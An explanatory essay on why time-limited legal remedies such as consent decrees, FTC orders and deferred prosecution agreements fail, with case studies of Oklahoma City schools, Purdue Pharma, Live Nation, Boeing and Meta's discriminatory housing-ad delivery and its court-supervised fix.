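# Why time-limited remedies fail and harmful systems return in new form

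## What is a time-limited remedy, and why does it have an end date?

A time-limited remedy is any measure against a harmful practice that has an end date or can lapse. Examples include settlements with regulators, court decrees, laws that expire and temporary bans. Critics often complain that the practice stops while the measure runs and then returns, sometimes under another name or through a technology the drafters did not foresee. Courts and regulators have dealt with this problem for about a century. It now also arises with AI companies, which can change or drop many of their own safety promises.

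Oklahoma City's schools show the pattern. In 1963 a federal district court found that the city had intentionally segregated them by race. Sending children to neighbourhood schools did not fix this, because the neighbourhoods were also segregated, so in 1972 the court ordered a busing plan. Five years later the judge closed the case, saying he did not expect the plan to be dismantled. Then, for the 1985–86 school year, the school board sent the youngest pupils back to neighbourhood schools. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Board of Ed. of Oklahoma City v. Dowell* (1991), 11 of the 64 elementary schools would become more than 90% Black, and 22 others would become more than 90% white and other minorities combined. The board's reason was that young Black children had to ride farther to school as outlying neighbourhoods integrated. Black families went back to court and called the plan a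 return to segregation.

### Kinds of remedy

A plain settlement is a contract that binds whoever signed it. If one side breaches it, the other can sue for damages or an order to perform. A consent decree is a settlement that a judge enters as a court order. The terms may be identical, but the court can punish a breach as contempt.

The U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer deception, can also issue consent orders without a judge. A company can sign one without admitting liability, but if it breaks the order, the government sues in federal court for penalties. Google paid $22.5 million in 2012 over an order less than a year old, and Facebook's 2019 settlement came to $5 billion, according to *FTC Consumer Protection Orders*, by the defence lawyers Villafranco and deLorimier (2025). An order also makes the next case easier to win, because the agency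 need only show that the company broke the terms, without proving again that the conduct was illegal (FTC, Federal Register, 1995). The terms can cover "like and related" practices as well as the one the agency caught, which lawyers call fencing in.

In a deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors file criminal charges but suspend them for a set period, then drop them if the company complies. The company typically promises to run a compliance programme, report misconduct and cooperate. If prosecutors decide it has broken these promises, they can go ahead with the charges, usually on facts the company has already admitted. A non-prosecution agreement works in much the same way, except that prosecutors file no charges in court.

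A sunset clause ends a law or a legal power on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. Until then, officials enforce it like any other law. Afterwards, doing what it banned carries no penalty unless another law forbids it. Opponents can wait for the law to expire instead of having to repeal it, while supporters have to win another vote to keep it.

A moratorium is a temporary halt to an activity, either for a fixed period or until a condition is met. A legislature can impose one on everyone in its jurisdiction and penalize violations. When scientists or companies declare a halt among themselves, it binds only those who join, and anyone who breaks it loses little beyond the others' respect.

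A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. It is enforced mainly by customers, journalists, staff and investors. Breaking it mostly damages the company's reputation, although a regulator may step in if the broken promise deceived consumers. AI developers' safety frameworks, which are their published policies on testing for dangerous capabilities, began as voluntary commitments.

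### How long they last

American lawyers often say that an FTC order lasts 20 years, an antitrust decree seven to ten, and a deferred prosecution agreement about three. All three figures appear in Villafranco's Bloomberg Law opinion article, *The FTC's 20-Year-Consent-Order Policy Is Burdensome and Unfair* (2026). Official documents only partly support them.

Orders that the FTC issues itself last 20 years by default, under a policy adopted in 1995. If the government sues over a breach while the order is in force, the 20 years start again, unless the suit fails. Twitter, now X, came under an order in 2011 that renewed in 2022. Orders that the FTC obtains from federal courts generally have no end date. The 20-year default may soon change. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told MLex (2026) that staff were reviewing it and that many recent orders had different durations. As of August, the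 agency had not officially changed it (Bridegan and Karman, 2026, *You Settled With the FTC; Now Comes a 20-Year Consent Decree*).

The Department of Justice (2018) says antitrust decrees usually last ten years, a practice it adopted in 1979, though practitioners cite seven. Older decrees often had no end date, and nearly 1,300 of them were still open in 2018.

Three years is now closer to the maximum length of a criminal agreement than the average. Galeotti (2025), in *Focus, Fairness, and Efficiency in the Fight Against White-Collar Crime*, instructed federal prosecutors in the Justice Department's Criminal Division to exceed three years only in "exceedingly rare cases" and to keep checking whether agreements could end early. According to the National Law Review, a 2026 department-wide policy offers some companies that report their own misconduct a non-prosecution agreement shorter than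 three years, with no outside monitor. Deferred prosecution agreements have also become uncommon. The law firm Paul, Weiss counted three in 2025, compared with 21 guilty pleas.

### Why remedies end

In 1991 the Supreme Court ruled five to three against the Oklahoma City families on how long such decrees should last, holding that federal supervision of local schools had always been a temporary measure. A judge may end a decree once the board has complied in good faith for a reasonable time, is unlikely to go back to its old ways, and has removed the traces of past segregation as far as practicable. The appeals court had used a much stricter test from a 1932 case about meatpacking companies, which required a defendant to show "grievous wrong" from unforeseen conditions. The justices thought the comparison was poor because the meatpackers had agreed to stay out of the grocery business forever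 and had then spent a decade trying to frustrate the decree.

In his dissent, as printed in Education Week (1991), Justice Thurgood Marshall argued that a decree has not achieved its purpose while any condition persists that is likely to convey the message of inferiority behind segregation. The disagreement is partly about whether the harm was officials sorting children by race or the existence of one-race schools. It is also about prediction, because under the majority's test a judge must forecast whether the defendant will discriminate again. The judge in Oklahoma City had made such a forecast in 1977, less than a decade before the new plan.

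A year later, in *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court made decrees easier to loosen before they end. Officials in Boston had agreed in 1979 to build a jail with a single cell for each detainee, based on a projection that the number of male prisoners would fall from 245 to 226. The number rose instead, and the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells. The Court held that a party may have a decree modified if it shows a significant change in facts or law and the modification is suitably tailored to that change. Inconvenience is not enough, and courts will ordinarily refuse a party that anticipated the problem when it signed.

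Both rulings concern public bodies, so they apply only partly to companies. The school case rests partly on returning power to local government, a reason that doesn't apply to corporations. Goldfarb (1997), in *Keeping Rufo in Its Cell*, found lower courts divided on whether the looser standard for changes extends beyond public institutions.

With companies, the usual official reason is that orders become outdated. The Justice Department's review of its old antitrust decrees looked for defendants that had died or dissolved and for products that nobody made any more. One decree, about suppliers of pre-printed newspaper pages, by then only restricted a merger between two organisations, and the department noted that a 1976 law on merger notices had taken over that purpose. A decree like that can end without consequence, so any count of expired remedies that "worked" needs to account for those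 that had nothing left to restrain.

The argument that orders go out of date is weaker for orders against deceiving customers. In 1995 AARP, which represents older Americans, the Center for Science in the Public Interest and a working group of state attorneys general objected that an order to stop lying does not go out of date. The FTC largely agreed, and wrote that it could reasonably have kept the basic prohibitions in consumer orders for thirty years. It chose a uniform twenty years mainly because lawyers would otherwise argue over which clauses were basic and which were extra. It also wanted to save administrative work. Robert Pitofsky, then the chairman, said in the FTC announcement that clearing out old orders would free the agency to pursue current offenders. Thousands of orders lapsed at the start of 1996.

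Companies also bargain for an end date. They settle to avoid bad publicity and a long lawsuit, then find that the order itself is expensive. Bridegan and Karman describe outside assessments every two years and compliance reports that a senior officer signs under penalty of perjury, and they advise clients to press for a shorter term before signing. Still, the FTC's history suggests that regulators can get settlements without offering an end date. For decades before 1995, companies signed FTC orders that had none, and many still sign indefinite ones in federal court.

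Lawmakers have a different motive, which the legal scholar Jacob Gersen described in *Temporary Legislation* (2007). A short term lets a legislature see how a measure works before committing to it. On this view, the expiry date is a deadline for evaluating the measure, which is possible only if someone collects evidence in the meantime.

### The case against long terms

Villafranco and deLorimier make the fullest argument for shorter FTC orders. Both defend companies in FTC cases, and the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, published their paper. Their historical point is a good one. The early FTC could not fine a company for a first offence, so a long order was its only hold over a wrongdoer. Today many of its rules carry penalties from the start. (The hold is still worth something: in 2021 the Supreme Court barred courts from awarding restitution in one important class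 of FTC cases.)

Detailed duties also age badly. A 2004 order required the internet company AOL to obtain customers' consent by first-class mail. The FTC conceded in 1995 that an old order can leave a company more cautious than its rivals long after the managers responsible have gone. Other agencies often issue much shorter orders. By one count, 73% of the orders that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had issued since May 2023 end entirely after five years, and about two-thirds of the Federal Communications Commission's end after three. These figures don't show whether the shorter orders worked.

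Their main statistical evidence is a list of 21 actions that the FTC has brought since January 2018 against people or companies already under its orders. Seventeen came within ten years of the order and 12 within five, from which they conclude that 20 years is far more than deterrence needs. The list doesn't fully support that conclusion. Two of the 17, a second case against Facebook and one against the footwear seller Gravity Defyer, are counted from a modified order. Both came more than ten years after the original order, which leaves 15. A ten-year term would also have ended the orders on Twitter and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid before the FTC sued, although the agency has up to five years to seek penalties for a breach that happened while an order was in force. Late breaches could equally be rare because old orders still deter them.

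The larger problem is that a count of broken orders covers only the time an order is in force, so it misses a company that complies with a 20-year order and relapses the year after it expires. Ferguson sensibly wants the length of an order to fit "the crime and the risk of recurrence", but setting a term that way requires evidence about what companies do after their orders expire.

### Sorting the failures

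People say "the remedy failed" about several different events. We can tell them apart by asking whether the harm returned, whether the same actor caused it, whether the method was the same, and whether the remedy was still in force.

| Failure | Did the harm return? | Same actor? | Same method? | Remedy still in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breach during the term | Yes | Yes | Yes, or another method that the terms cover | Yes |
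| Return after expiry | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, it ran to its end date |
| Return in new form | Yes | Perhaps not | Perhaps not; the actor or the method falls outside the terms | Either |
| Early termination | Sometimes | Either | Either | No, an official body or a legislature ended it before its date |

The end date may be to blame only when a harmful practice returns after the remedy expires, and even then the company might have relapsed for some other reason. Twitter's case was a breach during the term. The FTC alleged in 2022 that, while under the 2011 order, the company had used phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied for security to target advertising. A longer order would not have prevented that, though better enforcement might have. When a practice returns in a new form, the problem is probably the drafting, because a longer term doesn't help if the order doesn't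 cover the new product or seller.

A remedy can end early without any relapse. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant, because it judged that the order unduly burdened AI innovation (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). That decision alone doesn't show whether the harm came back. Distinguishing early termination, misconduct under supervision and misconduct after it matters most for companies such as Live Nation, the concert and ticketing group, and Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, because the two kinds of misconduct can look much the same from outside.

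Oklahoma City is a hard case on nearly every question. Whether the harm returned depends on the definition used. Marshall's would count the one-race schools, while the district court found no intent to discriminate and blamed private housing choices and economics. The same school board was involved, and although it did not return to its original method of separating children by race, its new method was close to the neighbourhood zoning that the court had found inadequate in 1965. The board argued that the judge's 1977 order had already ended the remedy, but the Supreme Court found the order too unclear to have dissolved the decree. What looked like a return after the remedy expired therefore happened while the decree was still formally in force, though no court had supervised it for eight years.

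## What happens when a supervised company's term runs out?

Unlike Oklahoma City's school board, some companies have gone wrong while under active supervision, so the end date matters less in their cases than it first appears to. Purdue Pharma admitted crimes that spanned its entire five-year agreement with a federal inspector general. Months before Live Nation's decree was due to expire, the Justice Department accused the company of breaking it. The department also concluded that Boeing had breached a three-year agreement with prosecutors.

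### Purdue Pharma

In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company, an affiliate of Purdue Pharma, pleaded guilty to marketing the opioid painkiller OxyContin as less addictive and less open to abuse than other pain medicines. The two companies agreed to pay more than $600 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement with Purdue Pharma L.P* (2020). Purdue Pharma, which sold the drug, did not plead guilty. That probably protected its business, because a convicted company can lose Medicare and Medicaid money, and federal health programmes provided over 30% of OxyContin revenue in 2012.

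Instead, Purdue Pharma signed a five-year agreement with the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* required a compliance programme under a senior manager who reported to the board at least quarterly. Medical, regulatory and legal staff had to review all marketing materials. Purdue had to set sales bonuses that did not encourage improper promotion, and it could pay doctors to speak only for a legitimate purpose. A Purdue employee did the day-to-day checking, and the company reported to the inspector general every year.

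In November 2020 Purdue Pharma pleaded guilty to three felonies. It admitted that from May 2007 to March 2017 it had conspired to defraud the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which limits how much of each opioid manufacturers can make. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*, Purdue had told the DEA that it had an effective programme to stop people diverting its drugs, but it continued to market opioids to more than 100 doctors and other prescribers whom it had good reason to suspect. It also asked for larger production quotas without telling the DEA that prescribers on its do-not-visit list had written more than 1.4 million OxyContin prescriptions.

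The company also admitted that from June 2009 it paid speaking and other fees to two doctors, partly to get them to prescribe more of its opioids. Those payments began about two years into an agreement that set specific rules on paid speakers.

Prosecutors probably chose May 2007 as the starting date because the earlier guilty plea came that month, so the conduct may be older. The inspector general may also have found the fraud on the DEA hard to detect, because the integrity agreement's stated purpose was compliance with the rules of federal health programmes and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the DEA is a separate agency with its own rules.

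Purdue's supervision term ended in 2012, and the inspector general closed the file in January 2013. The best evidence on what changed afterwards is a civil account that prosecutors attached to the company's 2020 plea agreement. Purdue denies the allegations except those it admitted in its plea. The account ranks prescribers in ten bands by the volume of opioids they prescribed.

| Practice | While the agreement ran | After it closed |
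|---|---|---|
| Sales visits | From 2010, representatives concentrated on the top three bands | From late 2013, at least 24 visits a year to each prescriber in the top four bands, with less choice for representatives |
| Data analyses to find suspicious prescribers | Ran until the end of 2012, though Purdue reviewed only a fraction of the names | None after 2012; sales staff could still report suspicions until 2018 |
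| Payments to doctors | Speaking and other fees from 2009 | Fees continued, including about $475,000 to one heavy prescriber and over $160,000 to another from 2013 |
| Pharmacies | Representatives visited pharmacies near large pain clinics | From 2015, Purdue paid three specialty pharmacies, which filled some prescriptions that others had refused |
| Medical software | No programme yet | From July 2016, alerts in doctors' record-keeping software to raise opioid prescriptions |

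Purdue admitted that the software alerts were a kickback scheme, in which it paid the software's maker, Practice Fusion, nearly $1 million. The alerts appeared about 230 million times before they stopped in 2019.

The biggest change in ordinary marketing was a campaign called Evolve to Excellence. In May 2013, four months after the inspector general closed the file, Purdue hired McKinsey, which prosecutors did not name, to find ways to raise OxyContin revenue quickly. McKinsey calculated that sales visits raised prescriptions by 53% among the heaviest prescribers and 33% among those in the middle of the range. Purdue then sent its representatives to the heaviest prescribers more often and had them encourage doctors to raise patients' doses.

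The evidence that Purdue waited for the agreement to end is weak, despite the timing. Prosecutors gave falling sales as the motive. In August 2010 Purdue replaced OxyContin with tablets that were harder to crush, and sales dropped, largely because people who had been snorting or injecting the drug switched to others. By June 2011 an executive expected to miss the budget by more than $1 billion. Richard Sackler, a board member from the family that owned Purdue, had been pressing for higher sales targets since January 2010, midway through the agreement.

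Purdue was also lax about suspicious doctors throughout the term. In August 2010 it told representatives to stop visiting a doctor who, according to a local pharmacy manager, was known as the "Candyman". In October 2011 it let them resume visits. Another doctor at one time prescribed more opioids under Medicare than anyone else in the country, and his clinic had long queues outside and drug deals in the car park. Purdue's own staff filed at least five reports of concern about him in little more than a year. Representatives visited him more than 100 times between January 2010 and March 2013, and Purdue put him on the do-not-visit list only after he lost his medical licence.

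Purdue's supervision ended with the agreement, shortly before the company's most aggressive campaign. The inspector general no longer received annual reports and could no longer use the penalties that such agreements normally carry, which include fines and, for serious breaches, exclusion from Medicare. It is hard to say whether continued supervision would have stopped the campaign, since it had not stopped the payments to speakers. Of the changes, the end of the data analyses fits the dates most closely, and prosecutors did not say why the analyses ended.

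Purdue's conduct therefore falls into more than one category on the four-question test for sorting failures. The speaker fees breached the agreement during its term. Purdue also deceived the DEA during the term, but the agreement arguably didn't cover that conduct, so it's closer to a return in new form. The 2013 campaign came after the term expired, though it mostly intensified what Purdue was already doing.

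The government did not put Purdue under a second supervised term. The 2020 plea agreement ruled out probation, and the wider settlement required the company, by then bankrupt, to stop operating in its current form. In April 2026 a judge imposed a $3.544 billion fine and $2 billion in forfeiture. The U.S. Department of Justice said it would credit up to $1.775 billion against the forfeiture for value that went to state, local and tribal governments. The judge also ordered Purdue's chairman, Steve Miller, to apologise to victims in the courthouse, according to Fox Business' *Purdue Pharma sentenced to $5.5B in opioid criminal case*. Days later Purdue ceased operations and re-emerged as a nonprofit, Knoa Pharma, with a new board and a focus on treating opioid addiction (NTD's *Purdue Pharma Dissolves in Bankruptcy, Names Board of Nonprofit Successor*). This structural remedy doesn't depend on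 anyone checking the old company's behaviour until a set date.

### Live Nation and Ticketmaster

Live Nation, the largest concert promoter in the United States, merged with Ticketmaster, the largest ticket seller, in 2010. The Justice Department worried that venues that chose another ticket seller would stop getting Live Nation's concerts, so it allowed the merger under a ten-year consent decree. The decree barred the merged company from retaliating against venues that used a rival, or making its concerts conditional on a Ticketmaster contract. The company also had to sell one ticketing business and license its software to AEG, a competing promoter.

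No outside monitor checked whether Live Nation obeyed, so the department depended heavily on complaints from venues, which had good reason to stay quiet if they feared losing concerts.

In December 2019, about seven months before the decree was due to end, the department said Live Nation had repeatedly broken it by threatening to withhold concerts from venues. Live Nation disagreed and described the incidents as six isolated episodes among some 5,000 ticketing deals. The two sides settled in 2020 by extending the decree to the end of 2025, adding an outside monitor and setting a penalty of $1 million for each violation.

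The department later decided this was not enough. In May 2024, with more than a year of the extension left, it and dozens of states sued Live Nation for running an illegal monopoly and asked the court to separate the two businesses. The trial opened in March 2026. The federal government settled after one week, but 33 states and Washington, D.C. continued the case.

On 15 April the jury found for the states on every core federal antitrust claim. According to *Live Nation Legal Tracker* (Houghton, 2026), it decided that Ticketmaster had illegally monopolised ticketing for major concert venues, and that Live Nation had illegally monopolised large amphitheatres and forced artists who wanted to play in them to use its promotion services. The jury put the average overcharge at $1.72 per ticket, which the law triples to $5.16.

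In July, Houghton (2026) reported in *Live Nations Demands Judge Overturn Monopoly Jury Verdict* that Live Nation wants the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that nobody proved economic harm to venues and that emotion swayed the jury. By late November, Judge Arun Subramanian had not ruled. If the verdict stands, the states will ask for a breakup at a remedies trial that could begin in February 2027. Live Nation plans to appeal, so a breakup order would probably not take effect before 2028.

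Under the Tunney Act, the judge also has to decide whether the federal settlement is in the public interest. The settlement would extend the ban on retaliation by eight years and let Live Nation keep Ticketmaster. New exclusive ticketing contracts would be limited to four years, and Ticketmaster's main service fee at Live Nation's own amphitheatres could not exceed 15%. Outside promoters could sell up to half their tickets through rival platforms. Live Nation would also have to sell 13 venues and pay $280 million into a fund for the states' claims.

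In its main defence of the deal, the department told the judge that it would free artists and venues much sooner than anything the states could win, according to Law360's *DOJ Defends Live Nation Deal As Boosting Competition Sooner*. This is a reasonable point, given the likely appeals.

Competitors argue that the deal would change too little. ArtistDirect's *AEG and Promoter Louis Messina Urge Judge to Reject DOJ Settlement* (2026) reports AEG's estimate that Ticketmaster would keep about 6,500 of 7,500 annual events at major venues, and that the deal would open only about 170 more events to rivals. SeatGeek, another ticket seller, told the judge that venues feared losing Live Nation's shows if they switched, and that it had offered them "retaliation insurance". Both companies would gain from a tougher remedy, so their claims need some caution. Law360's *AGs Have 'Significant Concerns' With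 DOJ's Live Nation Deal* reports that the states also have doubts and have asked to see how the department and Live Nation reached the deal.

Speed doesn't help much if Live Nation breaks the rules, and the department's history with the company is the best evidence that it might. The settlement would continue a ban that the department says Live Nation broke repeatedly in the first decade it was in force.

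An expiry date cannot explain that record, because both the 2019 accusation and the 2024 lawsuit came while the decree was in force. If the department was right about the threats to venues, the same company was plainly doing what the decree prohibited. Other conduct seems to have been outside the decree, whose main rules protected venues choosing a ticket seller and did little for fans or for artists choosing a promoter. In September 2025 the FTC and seven states sued Live Nation and Ticketmaster, alleging that they hid mandatory fees until late in the checkout and let brokers get around ticket limits. The companies are contesting the case, though a judge has refused to dismiss it. Extending the 2010 decree would not have dealt with either complaint.

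The end date would matter more under the new settlement. When the settlement expired, around 2034, Live Nation would still own Ticketmaster and have much the same reason to favour it. The venue sales would not be reversed, but the ban on retaliation would lapse.

### Boeing

Two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021 prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the Federal Aviation Administration about a flight-control system involved in the crashes, and signed a deferred prosecution agreement with the company the same day. Boeing admitted wrongdoing, accepted a fine of almost $250 million and promised another $500 million to victims' relatives through a fund, according to The Texas Tribune (2023).

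The three-year agreement required Boeing to improve its programme for preventing and detecting fraud, and to meet prosecutors about its progress. Prosecutors did not appoint an independent monitor, so they relied mostly on what Boeing told them. Families of the victims tried to undo the deal. The aviation news site ch-aviation reported that in 2023 Judge Reed O'Connor found that the department had violated the families' rights by failing to consult them, but left the agreement in place because he attributed the violation to legal error rather than bad faith.

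On 5 January 2024, two days before the term was due to end, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 Max in flight. The panel, called a door plug, filled the space for an unused emergency exit. Nobody died. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it in place were missing when the aircraft left the factory.

In May 2024 the Justice Department determined that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up and enforce an adequate programme against fraud. Boeing said it believed it had complied. The agreement's term had ended by then, but prosecutors had a further six months under the agreement to decide whether to drop the charge, so they could still prosecute.

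Boeing agreed to plead guilty that July. Judge O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because of how the monitor would be chosen and how little say the court would have over the monitor's work. In 2025 the department, under a new administration, signed a non-prosecution agreement instead. Boeing would pay or invest $1.1 billion, covering fines, compensation and internal safety improvements, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It would also hire a compliance consultant in place of an independent monitor.

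O'Connor dismissed the charge in November 2025. According to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) by the families' lawyer, the judge wrote that the agreement was not consistent with the public interest but found no legal basis for blocking it. The Fifth Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court that covers Texas, rejected the families' challenge in March and declined to rehear the case in May (Curley (2026), *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*). A Delaware court dismissed a shareholder suit seeking to hold directors responsible for the safety problems behind the blowout (Law360, *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight*).

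The blowout happened because workers left out bolts, whereas the original offence was deceiving a regulator about an aircraft's design. Both involve the safety of the 737 Max, so whether the harm returned depends on whether we mean unsafe aircraft or fraud on the FAA. The breach that prosecutors identified was different from both. It was a weak compliance programme, and it happened during the term. Boeing escaped trial because officials dropped the charge, well after the term had expired.

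### Where the end date matters

Breaches during the term are common among the best-known failures, but those cases became famous because they went badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often breaches happen. Since 2018, the FTC has brought 21 actions against people or companies already under its orders. That shows breaches are a regular part of its work, but it doesn't show what share of orders are broken.

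Misconduct is also easier to find during a term, because a supervised company has to file reports, meet officials and sometimes admit a monitor, and most of this stops when the term ends. Some breaches can only happen during a term. Boeing's weak compliance programme counted as a breach because Boeing had promised a better one, and the same weakness after expiry would not have broken the agreement. Comparing recorded misconduct before and after the end date will therefore tend to make the later period look better than it was.

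An approaching end date can be useful if it makes officials check. The department accused Live Nation of violations in the last year of its original decree, while the department could still ask the court for an extension, and the extension brought a monitor and fixed penalties. Boeing's deal also required prosecutors to either drop the charge or say why not. If the door plug had held for another few weeks, they would still have had until July 2024 to decide, though probably with much less public pressure. But the inspector general closed Purdue's agreement about three and a half years after the illegal payments to speakers began.

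A company that expects officials to review its conduct only before the deadline can relax once they have finished, and misconduct in the last weeks may not come to light until the remedy has lapsed. Boeing's agreement dealt with part of this problem by giving prosecutors six months after the term ended to act on breaches during the term that they discovered late. They could not use the agreement to act on anything Boeing did after the term.

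## How does the same harm come back under a new name or through new technology?

A company can obey every term of a remedy and still cause the same harm if the terms cover only some of the ways of causing it. Meta's housing adverts are the best-documented example. Over about six years the company, called Facebook until 2021, renamed one advertising tool, withdrew others and rebuilt another. According to the Justice Department, it still steered housing adverts towards some users and away from others by race and sex. In 2022 Meta agreed to limit the skew itself, under court supervision that ended on 27 June 2026.

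### How Facebook could leave people out

The Fair Housing Act, a permanent US law, forbids discrimination in housing and housing adverts on grounds that include race, religion, sex, disability and having children. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022) alleges that Facebook broke this law at every stage of choosing an audience. An advertiser could pick traits from menus and exclude, for example, parents of toddlers, or upload a list of its customers and have a tool called Lookalike Audience find similar users. Facebook's software then chose which of the eligible users would see the advert.

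That last choice works by auction. Whenever Meta has a chance to show someone an advert, it scores every advert aimed at that person, according to Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the advert. The advert with the highest score wins. If the software predicts that men are more likely than women to click on an advert for a flat, more men will see it, even if the landlord asked to reach everyone. Meta usually sets the bids too, and advertisers don't see any of these numbers.

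### A new label for the same menu

Facebook's early promises dealt with the targeting options it offered advertisers. In November 2016 it acknowledged that landlords could exclude users by "ethnic affinity", a set of categories such as "African American (US)", and said it would disable the option for housing adverts. Within a year it had renamed the categories "multicultural affinity" without otherwise changing them. In November 2017 it approved rental housing adverts that excluded users with African American, Asian American or Hispanic affinities.

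Facebook argued that the categories recorded an interest in a culture, not a user's own race. The department responded by citing the company's sales talk, in which a Facebook executive told a panel in March 2016 that the system could identify people in the "African American demographic". Facebook also said by the end of November 2017 that it had dealt with adverts that excluded mothers, but in early 2018 it approved housing adverts that excluded parents of toddlers and teenagers.

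No court order covered Facebook's adverts at the time, so the commitments the company broke were voluntary. The new label gave Facebook no legal protection, but it let the company describe what looked like a racial category as something else.

### The 2019 settlement and the replacement tool

In March 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and other civil rights groups sued Facebook, alleging that its audience tools let advertisers discriminate by race, national origin, sex, disability and family status (*Settlement Agreement and General Release* (2019)). The parties settled a year later. Under the settlement, advertisers of housing, jobs and credit could no longer target by sex, age, multicultural affinity or ZIP code, and the area they targeted had to include everywhere within at least 15 miles of a chosen address or city centre (ACLU, *Joint Statement* (2019)).

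Facebook also agreed to stop using sex, age, religion, ZIP code and group membership to build lookalike audiences for these adverts. It called the new version Special Ad Audience. Researchers soon tested both tools with a source list made up entirely of men. The old tool delivered the advert to an audience that was 99% male, and the new one to an audience that was more than 95% male.

The results for race were similar. Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, gave the old tool a list of 10,000 Black people. The resulting audience included 61% of a separate list of 900,000 Black people, but only 16% of a matching list of white people. The new tool's audiences were slightly less skewed. The researchers called this evidence suggestive because they could check only the people in each audience who were also on their North Carolina lists.

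The new tool failed because other data about a person, such as the pages they like and the sites they visit, are strong indicators of sex and race. According to the department, Facebook employees acknowledged in 2018 that removing the protected traits would not be enough. The settlement restricted the data the tool could use but did not limit how skewed the resulting audience could be.

The 2019 changes also left the delivery software unchanged. In the same month as the settlement, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with discrimination in both targeting and delivery. Part of the harm came back through the replacement tool, and part had never stopped, because the settlement did not cover the software that caused it. The department also alleged that in April 2021 credit advertisers could still use targeting options that Facebook had said were prohibited.

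### A limit on the result

HUD's charge led to a federal lawsuit in June 2022, which Meta settled the same day. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum and about half a minute of its 2021 advertising revenue. By contrast, its 2026 settlement with 29 states over harm to children could cost up to $17.1 billion (Deese, 2026, *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms*). The important terms of the 2022 settlement required Meta to stop using Special Ad Audience for housing adverts and to build software that would make the people who saw each advert more closely resemble those eligible to see it. Meta named this software the Variance Reduction System.

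The U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) gave the government some leverage at the start. The two sides had until the end of 2022 to agree how much the system had to achieve. If they agreed, the settlement would run for four years; otherwise it would become void and the lawsuit could go ahead. They reached final agreement in January 2023, after a short extension.

The measure they use is called variance. It compares two shares for each group of users. The eligible ratio is the group's share of all the adverts that the eligible audience saw on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the showings, or impressions, of the advert in question. For each advert:

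variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, counted this way, but 40% of an advert's impressions go to men and 60% to women. The differences are |0.5 − 0.4| = 0.1 and |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.1, and half their sum is 0.1, or 10%. Halving the sum corrects for counting each misplaced impression twice, once as a shortfall for men and once as an excess for women. If the advert had 1,000 impressions, Meta would have to move 100 of them from women to men to match the eligible audience.

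Meta calculates variance separately for sex and for race. For race it uses four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and everyone else. It estimates race from people's surnames and where they live.

The eligible ratio is open to question as a baseline because it depends partly on how Meta delivered earlier adverts. Someone who saw 300 adverts last month counts ten times as much as someone who saw 30. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for civil rights lawyers, argues that the goal should not depend on past delivery at all.

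Once an advert is running, the system regularly measures the variance so far and raises or lowers the bid for each potential viewer to bring the shares back towards the eligible ratio. It uses the latest variance and a numerical summary of the person to predict which adjustment will help, without receiving the person's sex or race. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that, if this works, the effect is no different from using sex and race directly. Facebook's other data could therefore stand in for both traits well enough to correct the skew, which also helps explain why removing the traits in 2019 had done so little.

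### The targets

The settlement requires a certain percentage of housing adverts, which the parties call coverage, to stay under a set variance. The targets rose in stages during 2023, as the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) told the court. They are lower for race than for sex. The table covers adverts with more than 1,000 impressions, which are the vast majority. The achieved figures come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

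| Measure | Target by April 2023 | Target by December 2023 | Achieved, May to August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance of 10% or less | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance of 5% or less | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

The advert in the worked example, with its 40/60 split, would pass at the 10% level but fail at the 5% level. For adverts with at least 300 impressions, the final targets were one to six points lower, and Meta beat those too.

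Guidehouse, a consulting firm that Meta proposed and paid and the department approved, reviewed Meta's figures every four months. Its calculations matched Meta's exactly, but it worked from totals that Meta supplied. It also built artificial data to test whether Meta's sampling and privacy protections distorted the results, and found that the calculations left out some impressions, for instance where Meta did not know a user's sex. It concluded that these problems were too small to affect compliance. But it ran no adverts of its own and, according to Imana and colleagues, received no information about costs.

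### What independent tests found

Imana and colleagues ran pairs of their own adverts on Meta, with the system on for one copy and off for the other. Advertisers can't turn the system off, but it starts automatically when they label an advert as housing, so the researchers labelled only one copy in each pair. They advertised things other than housing, such as a hair product, golf, university courses and insurance, because Meta rejects housing adverts that lack the label.

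The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records and had equal numbers of Black and white men and women. Each of the six adverts was tested for both race and sex on three separate audiences, making 36 pairs. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and averaged about 1,500 impressions.

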